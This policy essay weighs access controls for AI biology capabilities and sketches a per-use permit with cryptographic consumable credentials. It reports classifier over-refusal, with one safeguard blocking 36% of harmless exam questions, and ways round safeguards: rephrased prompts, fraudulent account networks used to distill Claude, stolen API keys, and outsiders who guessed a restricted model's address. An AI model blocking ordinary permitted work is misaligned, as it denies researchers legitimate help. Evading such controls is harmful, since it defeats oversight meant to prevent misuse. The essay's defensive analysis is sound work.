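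Data is worth controlling because a biology model can be hard to build without it. One of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed described such tools as a condensed form of their training data. Releasing the code does less harm if outsiders can get the computers but not the crucial measurements. Evo 2, however, could be retrained because the data it lacked was easy to find.

Controls would therefore work best on new experimental results that are not yet public, and would do little about virus genomes that thousands of people have already copied. They could also slow down the virologist, who needs to compare her results with other laboratories' and may want to train a model herself. Some of this friction already exists. GISAID, which runs a widely used database of influenza and other virus genomes, asks users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms.

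Small organizations have also started to manage hazardous data themselves. After a study of how AI-designed sequences could evade DNA screening, Microsoft and the biosecurity organization IBBIS announced tiered access to the study's data and tools. An organization with similar materials told Carter and Butchello that it was considering checking each user's identity, affiliation and reason for the request, and requiring a signed agreement that would depend on the materials requested. It expected each check to take staff time, which is tolerable when a scientist downloads a dataset once but much less so when she uses a model every day.

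### How much legitimate biology gets blocked

OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers doing beneficial work. The amount of friction is hard to estimate because the available figures measure different things.

SecureBio's BioTIER test uses benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts to measure whether a model refuses the right ones. A very capable model should answer the benign prompts and refuse the high-risk ones, whoever asks. A verification program would naturally cover the dual-use prompts, since a virologist may need the answers and the public mostly doesn't. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models correctly refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts through both their own training and separate filters.

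A 90% refusal rate would still leave up to one in ten dangerous prompts answered, and an attacker can rephrase a refused prompt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who made seven attempts would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. This overstates the weakness, because attempts are not independent and a filter that catches one wording will often catch the next. The refusal rate on dangerous prompts also does not measure how often a vaccine company's own work will be interrupted.

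In a small 2026 test, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions (36%), while an older Claude model without the same classifier answered all of them. The classifier blocked every high-school biology question but only 73% of the virology questions, which suggests that it was detecting biology in general rather than danger.

The 36% result is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. The result depends heavily on how many of the 120 questions were about biology, and exam questions are not much like a researcher's requests. Anthropic can also change the classifier at any time without releasing a new model. The result is best read as evidence that the filter was very broad at the time of the test, as Anthropic itself had said.

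The 85% cut in biology blocks that Anthropic reported in August is also easy to misread, because the company has described it in two ways. It first applied the figure to all biology requests that went to the weaker model. In September, it said the same reduction applied to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower description fits better with the fact that professional research stayed blocked.

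Anthropic sometimes tests Fable and Mythos on the same tasks, which gives another measure of how much Fable's safeguards reduce performance. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference that Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. The gap is only 0.7 points, and the standard error on this test was around 4 points for earlier models. So the safeguards lower scores very little across science as a whole. The gap would very probably be larger on a test made up of virology tasks.

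Wybitul estimates that 0.85% of queries, or about one in 118, would face added friction under his design. That system doesn't exist, so the estimate doesn't measure how often a real classifier would misjudge a request. It is also an average over all chatbot users, most of whom never ask about viruses, so nearly all of the friction would fall on a few specialists, as with DNA orders.

The estimate shows why companies approve people instead of queries. Out of a million queries, 8,500 would trigger the control. If a person spent half an hour reviewing each one, the reviews would take 4,250 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one employee. A large AI service gets far more than a million queries. Per-use approval is practical only if each approval covers a whole task with many queries, or if software handles nearly all the approvals.

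These figures don't include the burden of delay. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, but in late August Anthropic told scientists that researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use its less capable Opus models. Those who got into the verification program soon afterwards had gone a few months without the best model. New models now come out so often that slow approval can leave a laboratory permanently one generation behind.

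### Equity, hosting costs and privacy

Checks on legitimacy tend to favor people at rich, well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello report that DNA suppliers and the experts they interviewed see this as a central concern, especially for researchers in poorer countries and at newer organizations. The AI companies' programs are similarly skewed. OpenAI's academic plan is for laboratories at American universities, and Anthropic's life sciences program began with American organizations.

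Carter and Butchello would let applicants prove themselves in several ways, including by giving a reasonable explanation when they lack the usual evidence. One of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to judge these cases. They also argue that hosted access can be fairer than open release, because a free download is of little use to a laboratory without powerful computers or the expertise to run the model. This argument is convincing, provided the hosted version is cheap. The flexible criteria are riskier, because a reasonable explanation is also the easiest evidence to invent. A newcomer could start with a small allowance and earn a larger one, which a yes-or-no decision about standing access doesn't allow.

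The cost of restricting access is a bigger obstacle for academic developers than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which host their models anyway. To restrict access to a protein design tool, a university group would have to pay for computing, legal advice on licenses and someone to check users, and keep all of this running after the student who built the tool has left. Releasing the model openly costs almost nothing. Many journals and funders also require open release, so a group that restricts its model may have trouble publishing. These pressures probably help explain why so many potentially dangerous tools are already open.

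Under the proposed remedy, funders would pay for hosting when developers manage access properly, and shared platforms would check users for many tools. A shared platform would spare the virologist from proving her identity to every group whose tool she wants to try. It would still be expensive, and some foreign scientists might not trust it if the US government ran it.

Some researchers worry about privacy too. One person told Carter and Butchello that scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Companies also fear revealing an unpatented drug.

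In the fall of 2026, Anthropic began phasing in a system for business customers called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The records stay on computing infrastructure that the customer controls, software checks them for misuse, and the customer does any human review by default. This protects trade secrets well, but the first person to read a warning about a dishonest scientist may be a colleague, who might know at once that something is wrong or might be too ready to believe an excuse.

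Per-use permits would make the privacy problem harder. The virologist's yearly application might mention only influenza vaccines, but forty statements of purpose would lay out her unpublished research almost step by step. Those statements would be valuable to her competitors, and perhaps to an attacker looking for ideas. A company that collected them would need to limit who could read them and delete them once they were no longer useful for investigating misuse.

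## How authorized access is diverted, from cold medicine to AI accounts

Vetting establishes who applied for access, but somebody else may use it. A patient might give a spare painkiller to his brother, or a researcher might lend her login to a student. Drug agencies have studied such diversion for decades, and AI companies have begun to publish their own cases.

### Where misused painkillers come from

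Every year SAMHSA, the US agency for substance abuse and mental health services, surveys Americans about their drug use. In 2024, about 8.0 million people aged 12 or older had misused a prescription painkiller in the past year. Those who remembered where they got the last one gave these answers:

| Source | Share | How a new prescription for each supply affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or relative, for free | 31.3% | Only through the number of leftover tablets |
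| Friend or relative, for money | 6.9% | Only through the number of leftover tablets |
| Friend or relative, without asking | 4.0% | Only through the number of leftover tablets |
| Prescription from one doctor | 40.5% | The doctor decides again each time |
| Prescriptions from several doctors | 1.9% | Each doctor decides again but may not know about the others |
| Dealer or other stranger | 7.6% | Little direct effect |
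| Theft from a clinic, hospital or pharmacy | 1.3% | None |
| Other | 6.4% | Unclear |

The shares for several doctors and for other sources are what remains after subtracting the figures that SAMHSA published.

The survey's broad definition of misuse includes taking a larger dose of one's own medicine than the doctor ordered. Of the respondents, 70.1% said they had mainly wanted to relieve physical pain, while only 9.1% had mainly wanted to feel good or get high. Many of the people in the "one doctor" row had therefore probably taken an extra tablet from their own bottle. A doctor who has to write a new prescription each time may notice that a patient ran out early, but only after the patient has taken the tablets.

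A refill ban affects the friends and relatives even less directly. Earlier rounds of the survey, covering adults aged 18 to 25, suggest that most of these friends and relatives had got the drug from a single doctor. The tablets were lawful until they were passed on at home. Smaller prescriptions would leave fewer spare tablets at home, but the Michigan surgeons responded to the refill ban by writing larger ones.

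Patients who collect opioid prescriptions from many doctors account for a small share of the supply. *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers"* (McDonald and Carlson, 2013) analyzed 146.1 million opioid prescriptions that American pharmacies filled in 2008, using a statistical model to group patients by how they used prescribers. The most extreme group, 0.7% of purchasers, got an average of 32 prescriptions from 10 prescribers and bought 1.9% of all opioid prescriptions. McDonald and Carlson presumed that these people were doctor shoppers, though pharmacy records don't show whether a patient was selling tablets or was very ill with badly coordinated care. The data also predate Kentucky's mandate and most others like it, so the share is probably lower today.

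Studies using other definitions have produced larger numbers, with doctor shoppers making up from 1% to 7.5% of opioid patients, according to *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020* (2025). The paper also cites California records in which doctor shoppers got 40% of their total dose from their main provider and only 9% from doctors who prescribed to them once. The main provider, who had the best chance of noticing a problem, was thus also the largest supplier. Reviewers of AI permits could similarly fail to notice a problem with a researcher they have approved many times.

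A doctor who checks only the patient's record in the database can miss a relative who shops among prescribers and pharmacies for opioids. *Assessment of Prescriber and Pharmacy Shopping Among the Family Members* covers 554,417 privately insured patients who filled opioid prescriptions in 2016. For 0.6% of the fills, at least one family member met the criteria for this kind of shopping, and in most of those cases the patient did not. If the 0.6% share held nationally, that would be about 1.2 million prescriptions a year, and the true number is probably higher because the data omit drugs bought with cash.

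The DEA's estimates of diversion for 2026 are very low, at 0.53% for hydrocodone and 0.69% for oxycodone, according to Pain News Network's *Illicit Use of Rx Opioids Down Significantly*. These figures probably omit most sharing between relatives, because nobody records it. In SAMHSA's survey, 9.8% of the people who used hydrocodone in 2024 misused it at least once.

The survey counts only each person's last occasion of misuse, so someone who took one borrowed tablet counts as much as someone who misuses the drug every day and may get it from a different source. The table also leaves out heroin and illegally made fentanyl. It is therefore useful for studying how lawful painkillers are diverted, but of little use for studying how people die from opioids.

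For an AI model, the closest equivalent of the generous relative is a colleague. Under standing access, the virologist could lend a student her account for months. A per-task permit would be safer because it would limit the student to the tasks she had open. But the student could also ask her to put a question to the model for him. If the question resembled her own work, no one could tell from the permit or the log who wanted the answer.

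### Cold medicine and the limit on each buyer

Pseudoephedrine is a clear example of the dual-use problem. It relieves a blocked nose, but people also make methamphetamine from it. Nearly everyone who buys it has a cold or an allergy, so regulators wanted to stop a few buyers without making millions of others see a doctor.

The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 put pseudoephedrine behind the pharmacy counter, required buyers to show identification, and limited each person to 9 grams a month, as *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* describes. Nobody reviews purchases within that limit. An adult who takes the maximum labeled dose of 240 milligrams every day uses 7.2 grams in 30 days, so the limit almost never stops someone buying only for themselves.

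The Act also required sellers to log each sale. Paper logs did little to stop a buyer who went from one pharmacy to the next, because the second clerk couldn't see what the first had sold. States then began to link their pharmacies electronically, so that software could refuse a sale that would take the buyer over the limit.

Organizers got around this by recruiting other people to buy for them. Someone with twenty recruits has twenty monthly allowances, and the software records twenty customers who are each within the legal limit. Kentucky linked its pharmacies in 2008, but the number of methamphetamine labs police found there rose sharply over the next three years. The system enforced the limit on each person well, but that no longer limited how much reached any one lab.

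Nationally, methamphetamine use and lab incidents trended downward for a few years after the limits began, according to *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*. Use then climbed again, and the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past year rose by 195% between 2010 and 2018. Some of that increase may be an artifact of the survey, since SAMHSA gave methamphetamine its own section in 2015. But the number of people with a methamphetamine use disorder rose by 53% after the survey changed, from 684,000 in 2016 to 1,048,000 in 2019.

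By then the supply had moved to Mexico, where producers make most of the methamphetamine that Americans use. They work on an industrial scale and largely use other chemicals, so a limit at an American pharmacy hardly affects them. Australia's supply may also have shifted abroad. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* reports that detections of amphetamines at the country's borders reached a record in 2012–2013, although detections also rise when border officers search more.

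The limits may still have been worth having, because home labs hurt the people who run them and anyone nearby, while smuggling drugs across a border doesn't poison the residents of an apartment building. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* reports that the International Narcotics Control Board, which oversees the United Nations drug treaties, regards the point where legal and illegal trade meet as one of the most valuable places to reduce supply. That seems right for small producers who depend on the local pharmacy, but it is much less convincing for organizations that can buy chemicals by the ton.

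Two states went further and required a prescription, Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010. Police then found far fewer labs in both. Oregon's result is hard to interpret because most of the decline from its 2004 peak came before the prescription rule, and neighboring states that only kept the drug behind the counter also had large declines. Mississippi's result is more persuasive because the state still had many labs when the rule took effect. Neither case shows that fewer people used methamphetamine. Both states dropped the requirement in January 2022.

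A prescription rule makes splitting harder because each recruit has to persuade a doctor. But it also requires a doctor's visit from everyone who wants pseudoephedrine for a cold, which is usually over before they can get a convenient appointment. Even the milder federal rule had a drawback that few people noticed at the time. Manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine to keep products on the open shelves, and millions of customers bought those instead of going to the pharmacy counter. In 2023 the FDA's advisers concluded that phenylephrine taken by mouth doesn't relieve congestion. A researcher who settles for a weaker AI model to avoid a permit could likewise end up with a tool that doesn't do the job, without realizing it.

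### Fraudulent accounts that copy a model

Recruiting people costs more than obtaining AI accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to distill Claude.

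Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the three companies used resellers that operate large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

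People most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting educational accounts, security research programs and startup programs. Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three. The pattern is particularly awkward for trusted access programs, such as those for biology, because they also give easier terms to applicants with a worthy purpose.

The campaigns grew during the year. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September, it had attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has accused seven Chinese laboratories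 of distillation since February.

At that peak, each account was making up to about 860 requests a day. The February accounts had averaged roughly 690 over their whole campaigns. A cap of 50 requests a day per account would have seriously hindered the Alibaba operation, which would have needed 60,000 accounts to sustain its peak. But resellers had already shown that they could run ordinary accounts by the tens of thousands, much as an organizer recruits more buyers of cold medicine. They would find it far harder to produce 60,000 biologists, each with an employer, a government ID and an approved project. Vetting therefore makes it hard to get around the cap by adding accounts, but the cap is still necessary because a few vetted accounts could otherwise copy a great deal.

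A cap of 50 requests would also be too low for some honest users. An AI agent that analyzes data for the virologist could easily make 860 calls to the model in a day, even if she never types that many questions herself. The permit would have to limit something closer to completed tasks, or set a different allowance for automated work.

An AI company has some advantages over a pharmacy in detecting split purchases. A pharmacy's log holds little more than names, dates and amounts, while Anthropic could also compare the content of requests. It noticed accounts that shared payment methods and sent similar requests with coordinated timing. But it needed a large volume of requests to do so, because a prompt that looks harmless alone becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times. Someone who divided one dangerous project among four approved colleagues would leave no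 such pattern.

Diverted requests can look genuine. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. Each of those requests would have come from a real person with a real question, so a careful reviewer would have found nothing wrong with it.

Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because it competes with the companies it names and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment. The attributions are based on technical records that outsiders can't inspect, although in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The claim that large numbers of fraudulent accounts existed is more credible than the exact division of blame among their users.

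The three February campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, and Anthropic did not say that they had gained access to its biology program. They are still relevant to biology because a general model needs the same skills to rebuild a biological design tool. Someone who copies a model's coding ability therefore also gets part of its biology ability.

### Stolen keys and a guessed address

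Someone who steals access to an account doesn't have to invent an identity. Software usually connects to an AI model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer's account. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims. Anthropic judges that such a campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven kinds of harm. A company can report only the misuse it detects, so these cases don't show how often accounts leak.

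Per-task permits would confine a thief to the tasks the key's owner had under way, but how much this helps depends partly on how fast the thief works. CyberScoop describes a break-in from the September report in which attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, attackers obtained more than 2,100 access credentials from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours.

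These were attacks on companies' computer systems, and a biology project would move more slowly. Even so, the thief might finish before the virologist received a weekly list of the permits used from her account. A message to her phone whenever somebody opens a permit would be better.

The clearest case of unauthorized users reaching a restricted model came in April 2026. Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding security flaws for general release and offered it to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could fix their software first. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private online forum also gained access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the breach, based on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

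*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's online location from what it knew of Anthropic's habits. Some of that knowledge came from an earlier leak at Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems (Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026) and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected (The Next Web, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*).

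David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. Suppose that 3,000 people can reach a model and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during any given month. The chance of at least one leak is then about 26% in the first month and 97% within a year. These numbers are invented, and leaks aren't really independent, but a leak becomes likely when enough people have access, even if each of them is very reliable. Lindner also said that China must already have the model, but the article offers no evidence for this.

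Per-task permits for the 40 companies might not have stopped this group, which apparently came in through a contractor's environment rather than a customer's account. If software checks permits only on customer accounts, requests from a contractor's environment are never checked. The model's own servers would have to refuse any request without a valid permit, including requests from contractors and the company's staff. Engineers who test the model all day would find this a nuisance and would probably ask for an exemption, which would restore standing access for a group that nobody outside the company vets.

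### What a copied answer is worth

A tablet can be taken only once, but a user can keep a model's answer and forward it to a hundred people without making another request. When her permit runs out, she can't get new answers, but she can still share the old ones.

The difference matters more as time passes. Suppose that 100 tablets leak from lawful patients every month and people take half of the leaked tablets in circulation each month. The number in circulation settles at 200 (100 / 0.5), measured just after each month's leak. If a new rule cuts the leak to 50 a month, the number falls toward 100 within a few months. Now suppose that 100 hazardous answers leak every month and nobody deletes any. After two years there are 2,400. The same rule would slow the growth to 50 a month, but the 2,400 would remain.

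So a late control is much less effective for answers than for tablets. The 2,400 answers would not all be equally harmful, however. Many would repeat one another, and some would become obsolete when a better model came out. If one of them gave a complete and correct plan, the rest might hardly matter, and a limit that reduced the total might make little difference.

A single plan is seldom enough for laboratory work. If a novice's cell culture keeps dying, the cause might be the temperature of one incubator or a bad batch of reagent, and an answer someone else received about a different laboratory may not help. He has to describe what happened, try the advice and ask again. Written instructions for much of biology have been in libraries for decades without making the work easy.

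If an attacker has to request help repeatedly, a per-use permit gives reviewers repeated chances to catch him. Suppose a reviewer detects a dishonest request 10% of the time. An attacker who needs one approval has a 90% chance of getting it, but if he needs twenty, his chance of never being caught is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The real chance is probably higher, since a false story that satisfied the reviewer once will usually satisfy her again. Still, more reviews make detection more likely, and standing access loses almost all of this advantage unless somebody reads the logs.

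The reply works less well for designs than for advice, because a genetic sequence is the same in every laboratory and a copied design is just as useful to whoever receives it. This suggests stricter permits for finished designs than for help with a failing experiment, and more reliance on DNA suppliers to catch the designs that leak anyway. It also suggests that a company could renew troubleshooting permits quickly, since copied advice is of little use to anyone else.

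Distillation is the harder objection because it defeats the argument from repeated requests. Copied answers help only with the questions the first user asked, but someone who trains a model on enough of them can ask it new questions, including questions about his own dying cells, and never has to come back to the company.

A consumable permission is plainly better against distillation than a yearly approval with no cap, because distillation takes so many outputs. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three in February, used 150,000 exchanges. At 100 exchanges per permit, that would have taken 1,500 approvals. Copying a single narrow skill might take far fewer exchanges, and nobody has published a figure for virology, so a company shouldn't assume that its limit is low enough.

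### Open-weight models as the other supply

Permits on hosted models also resemble the purchase limits on cold medicine in that both restrict only one source. People can avoid the restrictions by using another source, which was Mexico for methamphetamine and is any capable open-weight model for AI.

Many specialized biology tools are already open source, and a user who wants one of them has no reason to apply for a permit.

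The evidence is thinner for open-weight language models, which would have to replace a hosted model as an adviser. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI gave a version extra training in biology to test how capable an attacker could make it, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's High rating. That result was reassuring, but it came from the developer and covered one family of models that is now more than a year old. Neither trial with novices was designed to measure what an open-weight model adds, and the laboratory trial used leading hosted models.

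DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all publish open-weight models. If they trained these on Claude's outputs, a process called distillation, abilities that Anthropic meant to keep behind an account are now available without one. Anthropic warns that such copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and users can train away any that the developer adds. It is unknown how much of any model's biology ability came from Claude. These laboratories also have skilled researchers and their own training data, so not everything their models can do comes from copying.

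A permit protects only the capabilities that the hosted model has beyond the best free alternative. If open-weight models were a year behind, a permit on a new capability would give about a year of protection before anyone could download a model that offered the same help. That year could be valuable because vaccine developers and DNA screeners could use the stronger model in the meantime, and they would know roughly which capabilities were about to become freely available.

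After that, the permit would mostly inconvenience people who obey it, such as the virologist, because an attacker could run an open-weight model on a rented server without one. A company should therefore review its list of restricted capabilities whenever a strong open-weight model appears, and remove those that add little to what that model can do. It should be slow to remove tasks where the hosted model is easier to use or makes fewer mistakes. Running a large model takes money and some expertise, and a novice who couldn't manage that might still depend on the hosted one, just as some home producers of methamphetamine did not turn to importing when they lost their supply of cold tablets.

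To decide, the company would have to run its own test of the open-weight model. It could give that model to one group and the hosted model, with its safeguards off, to another group of similar skill, then compare how far each got with a harmless stand-in for the restricted task. Comparing exam scores wouldn't be enough, because two models can score alike while one gives advice that fails in the lab. If the two groups did about equally well, the permit would add little protection.

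## A per-use permit for a biology model, worked through

None of the AI companies' access programs described above issues a per-use permit for a biology model, so this example is invented. Its parts come from the drug and DNA rules, and its numbers, including the error rates and review times, are illustrative.

### One permit from request to expiry

The virologist's laboratory wants to update a poultry vaccine, which is also the example that Baum and colleagues use for DNA orders. She needs an AI model to compare the current vaccine with 30 recent strains of avian influenza and to suggest better versions of the vaccine protein. Part of the work involves predicting how the virus escapes antibodies, which the model refuses to do for the public. Her permit has these terms:

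| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Her institution's biosafety officer, though the AI company may refuse the permit |
| Users | The virologist and one named colleague, each with a physical security key |
| Purpose | Comparing the vaccine with 30 strains and designing replacements |
| Amount | 200 restricted requests and the release of 10 designs |
| Deadline | 30 days |
| Record | Every restricted request, logged under the permit's number |
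| Appeal | A second reviewer, within two working days |
| Urgent cases | 20 requests immediately, with the review afterwards |

She applies on Monday. The form takes 15 minutes, because software copies the approved organisms from the research registration her institution already holds. The biosafety officer signs it the same day. On Wednesday a reviewer at the AI company spends half an hour comparing the request with the laboratory's earlier permits and accepts it. The reviewer, who should not report to anyone with a sales target, can turn down a properly signed permit that looks wrong, just as a pharmacist can turn down a signed prescription.

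Before answering a restricted request, the server checks the user's security key, the permit number, the remaining balance and the date. Ordinary biology questions don't reduce the balance. By day 20 the laboratory has used 190 of its 200 requests, and the virologist asks for 50 more. The purpose hasn't changed, so the reviewer on duty can answer within an hour. Because top-ups are this quick, the laboratory has little reason to ask for extra requests at the start. On day 30 the permit closes and the company cancels any unused requests.

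A reviewer who refuses a permit has to give a reason the virologist can act on, such as a missing explanation of why the project needs a particular strain. If she appeals, a second reviewer decides without seeing the first one's conclusion. Some applicants will have no biosafety officer or will work in a country that doesn't issue the usual certificates. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes interim manual approval for such researchers.

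The urgent allowance works like a prescription that a doctor phones in. If poultry start dying on a Saturday, the virologist declares an emergency and gets 20 requests at once, and the biosafety officer signs or objects on Monday. The allowance has to be small because a thief could declare an emergency too. It doesn't cover releasing designs, since a DNA order usually takes days to fill.

### What counts as one use

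The permit above counts requests and designs, but a company could count other things. The choice determines what a reviewer can judge and how often honest users have to ask for a permit.

A single query is the easiest unit to count but the hardest to review, because a reviewer can learn little about a project from one question about a surface protein, and an AI agent can send hundreds of queries in a day. Users could also combine several questions into one query so that they need fewer approvals.

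A session, from login to logout, is a better unit for security than for review. It limits a thief to one sitting, but sessions don't correspond to pieces of research. The virologist might need thirty short sessions for one analysis, while an agent might run for a week in a single session.

A project with a fixed budget gives the reviewer a purpose to judge and a limit to enforce. Businesses already use something similar to control spending. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's staff and the language models it buys. The gateway issues signed tokens that can carry a "workflow budget", which caps a workflow's total spending across all its users. A token also expires no later than the login it came from, so a user can't extend access by requesting a new token.

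That budget is in money, which is a poor measure of hazard. Summarizing a thousand harmless papers might cost more than one dangerous answer. A biology permit therefore has to count restricted requests, perhaps giving more weight to the riskier kinds.

The permit also has to include a budget of requests. *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, by Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning, gives the example of a film service where a customer trades one ticket for the right to watch a film as often as she likes for 30 days. The ticket is consumable, but it gives her a month of standing access. A project permit with a deadline and no limit on requests would likewise give standing access until the deadline.

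The last candidate unit is a design released for synthesis. Releases are few, easy to count and close to the point where a file becomes a physical hazard, and each could produce a matching exemption token for the DNA order. But a user who can see the sequence can copy it without asking for a release, so the company would have to show her only the design's predicted properties until she uses one of her ten releases. This unit also leaves out advice, which is most of what a general model provides.

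The best arrangement is probably a project budget for everyday work and a separate count for released designs. The virologist then explains her project once, and the company keeps its closest scrutiny for ten sequences instead of 200 requests.

### Making a permission spendable only once

The doctor gives up a paper form when he uses it, but a digital permit is a file that its owner can copy perfectly. The biosafety officer's signature proves that he approved the permit, but it doesn't show whether anyone has already used it.

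*Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, by Bowers, Bauer and colleagues, describes a solution for a building where people open doors with their phones. To open a door, a phone assembles signed statements into a formal proof that its owner may enter. Ordinary logic lets a proof use the same fact any number of times, so it can't express permission to open an office only once. The paper therefore uses linear logic, in which drawing a conclusion uses up the premises behind it.

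Logic alone can't stop somebody from using a copy of a consumable credential in a second proof elsewhere. So each credential names a "ratifier", a server that counts its uses and must consent to every one. The ratifier signs its consent for one proof, which contains a random number that the door has just issued, so a copy of the consent won't work for the next request.

Bowers and colleagues count a credential as used once the proof is complete but before the door checks it. The phone would waste most of its credentials on dead ends if it used them up while searching for a proof. If the door used them up while checking the proof, the same proof could be valid one moment and invalid the next. An AI company should likewise confirm everything else about a request before it deducts a use, so that the virologist doesn't lose one because her security key needed replacing.

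Some actions use up two permissions at once. To release a design, the AI company would deduct one release from the project permit and the DNA screening system would create a token. If only the deduction went through, she would have lost a release without getting a token. Bowers and colleagues require either every ratifier or none to record the use, and enforce this with a cryptographic protocol for signing contracts remotely. The delay grew with the number of ratifiers but stayed within about two seconds for five, on Pentium 4-era desktop computers.

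A company that hosts its own model can do this more simply. Morgenstern and colleagues kept all use-once certificates in one central database, because they considered separate ratifiers slow and unnecessary for a centralized system. The software checks a certificate and marks it as spent in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together when one use is left could both find a balance of one and both succeed. The same database lists certificates that their issuers have revoked. A permit needs to be revocable as well as have a deadline, for example in case the virologist's colleague leaves the laboratory on day 12.

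A central database works only within one company. If several companies accepted the same permit, they would need a shared record of how many requests she had used, or she could use the full 200 at each of them.

### When a task fails halfway

The server might crash while the model is answering. If the company deducts a use from her permit at the start, she loses that use without getting her answer. If it waits until the end, a user could disconnect just before the last line and keep nearly the whole answer without losing a use.

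Designers of prepaid services get around this by reserving the largest possible charge and refunding the difference. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes this for language models. A user with a deposit of 100 units might have to reserve 10 for each request even though a typical one costs 2. Without refunds, she could make only 10 requests. If she gets 8 units back each time, she can make 46 before her balance falls below 10.

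A refund can also get lost. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) describes a credential that becomes invalid as soon as the user spends from it, after which the server returns a new one with the remaining balance. Invalidating the old credential stops two people from using copies at the same time, but if the server's reply gets lost, the user has nothing left to spend. The draft lets a server keep the refund for later collection, but also lets it delete the refund after a while, which forces the user to apply again. A permit system should keep the refund at least until the permit's deadline, because a new application could take days.

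Unlike a payment system, which returns money the service didn't spend, a permit system should return a use only if the user didn't receive the restricted information. If the model delivered nine tenths of an answer before the crash, that answer counts as a use, and the company should let her resume it without counting a second one.

### Hiding the user's identity

Cryptographers have known for decades how to verify a permission without learning who holds it, which could help keep the virologist's unpublished research private. In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, Chaum (1983) wanted electronic payments that would protect privacy and also take account of criminal use.

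In a blind signature, the issuer signs something it can't read. Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990), in *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, summarize one version, which depends on a large number *n* whose factors only the issuer knows. Without the factors, nobody can work out cube roots in arithmetic modulo *n*. Applied to a permit, the steps are:

1. The virologist's computer picks two random numbers, *x* and *r*. It scrambles *x* with a public function *f* and sends the issuer *r*³ · *f*(*x*).
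2. The issuer checks who she is, deducts one use from her allowance and returns the cube root, which is *r* · ∛*f*(*x*).
3. Her computer divides by *r* and keeps *x* and ∛*f*(*x*) as a token.
4. When she spends the token, anyone can cube the second number and confirm that it equals *f*(*x*), so the issuer must have signed it.

The issuer saw only a number disguised by *r*, so it can't match the token to her. The AI company keeps a list of the *x* values of spent tokens and rejects any token whose *x* is already on it.

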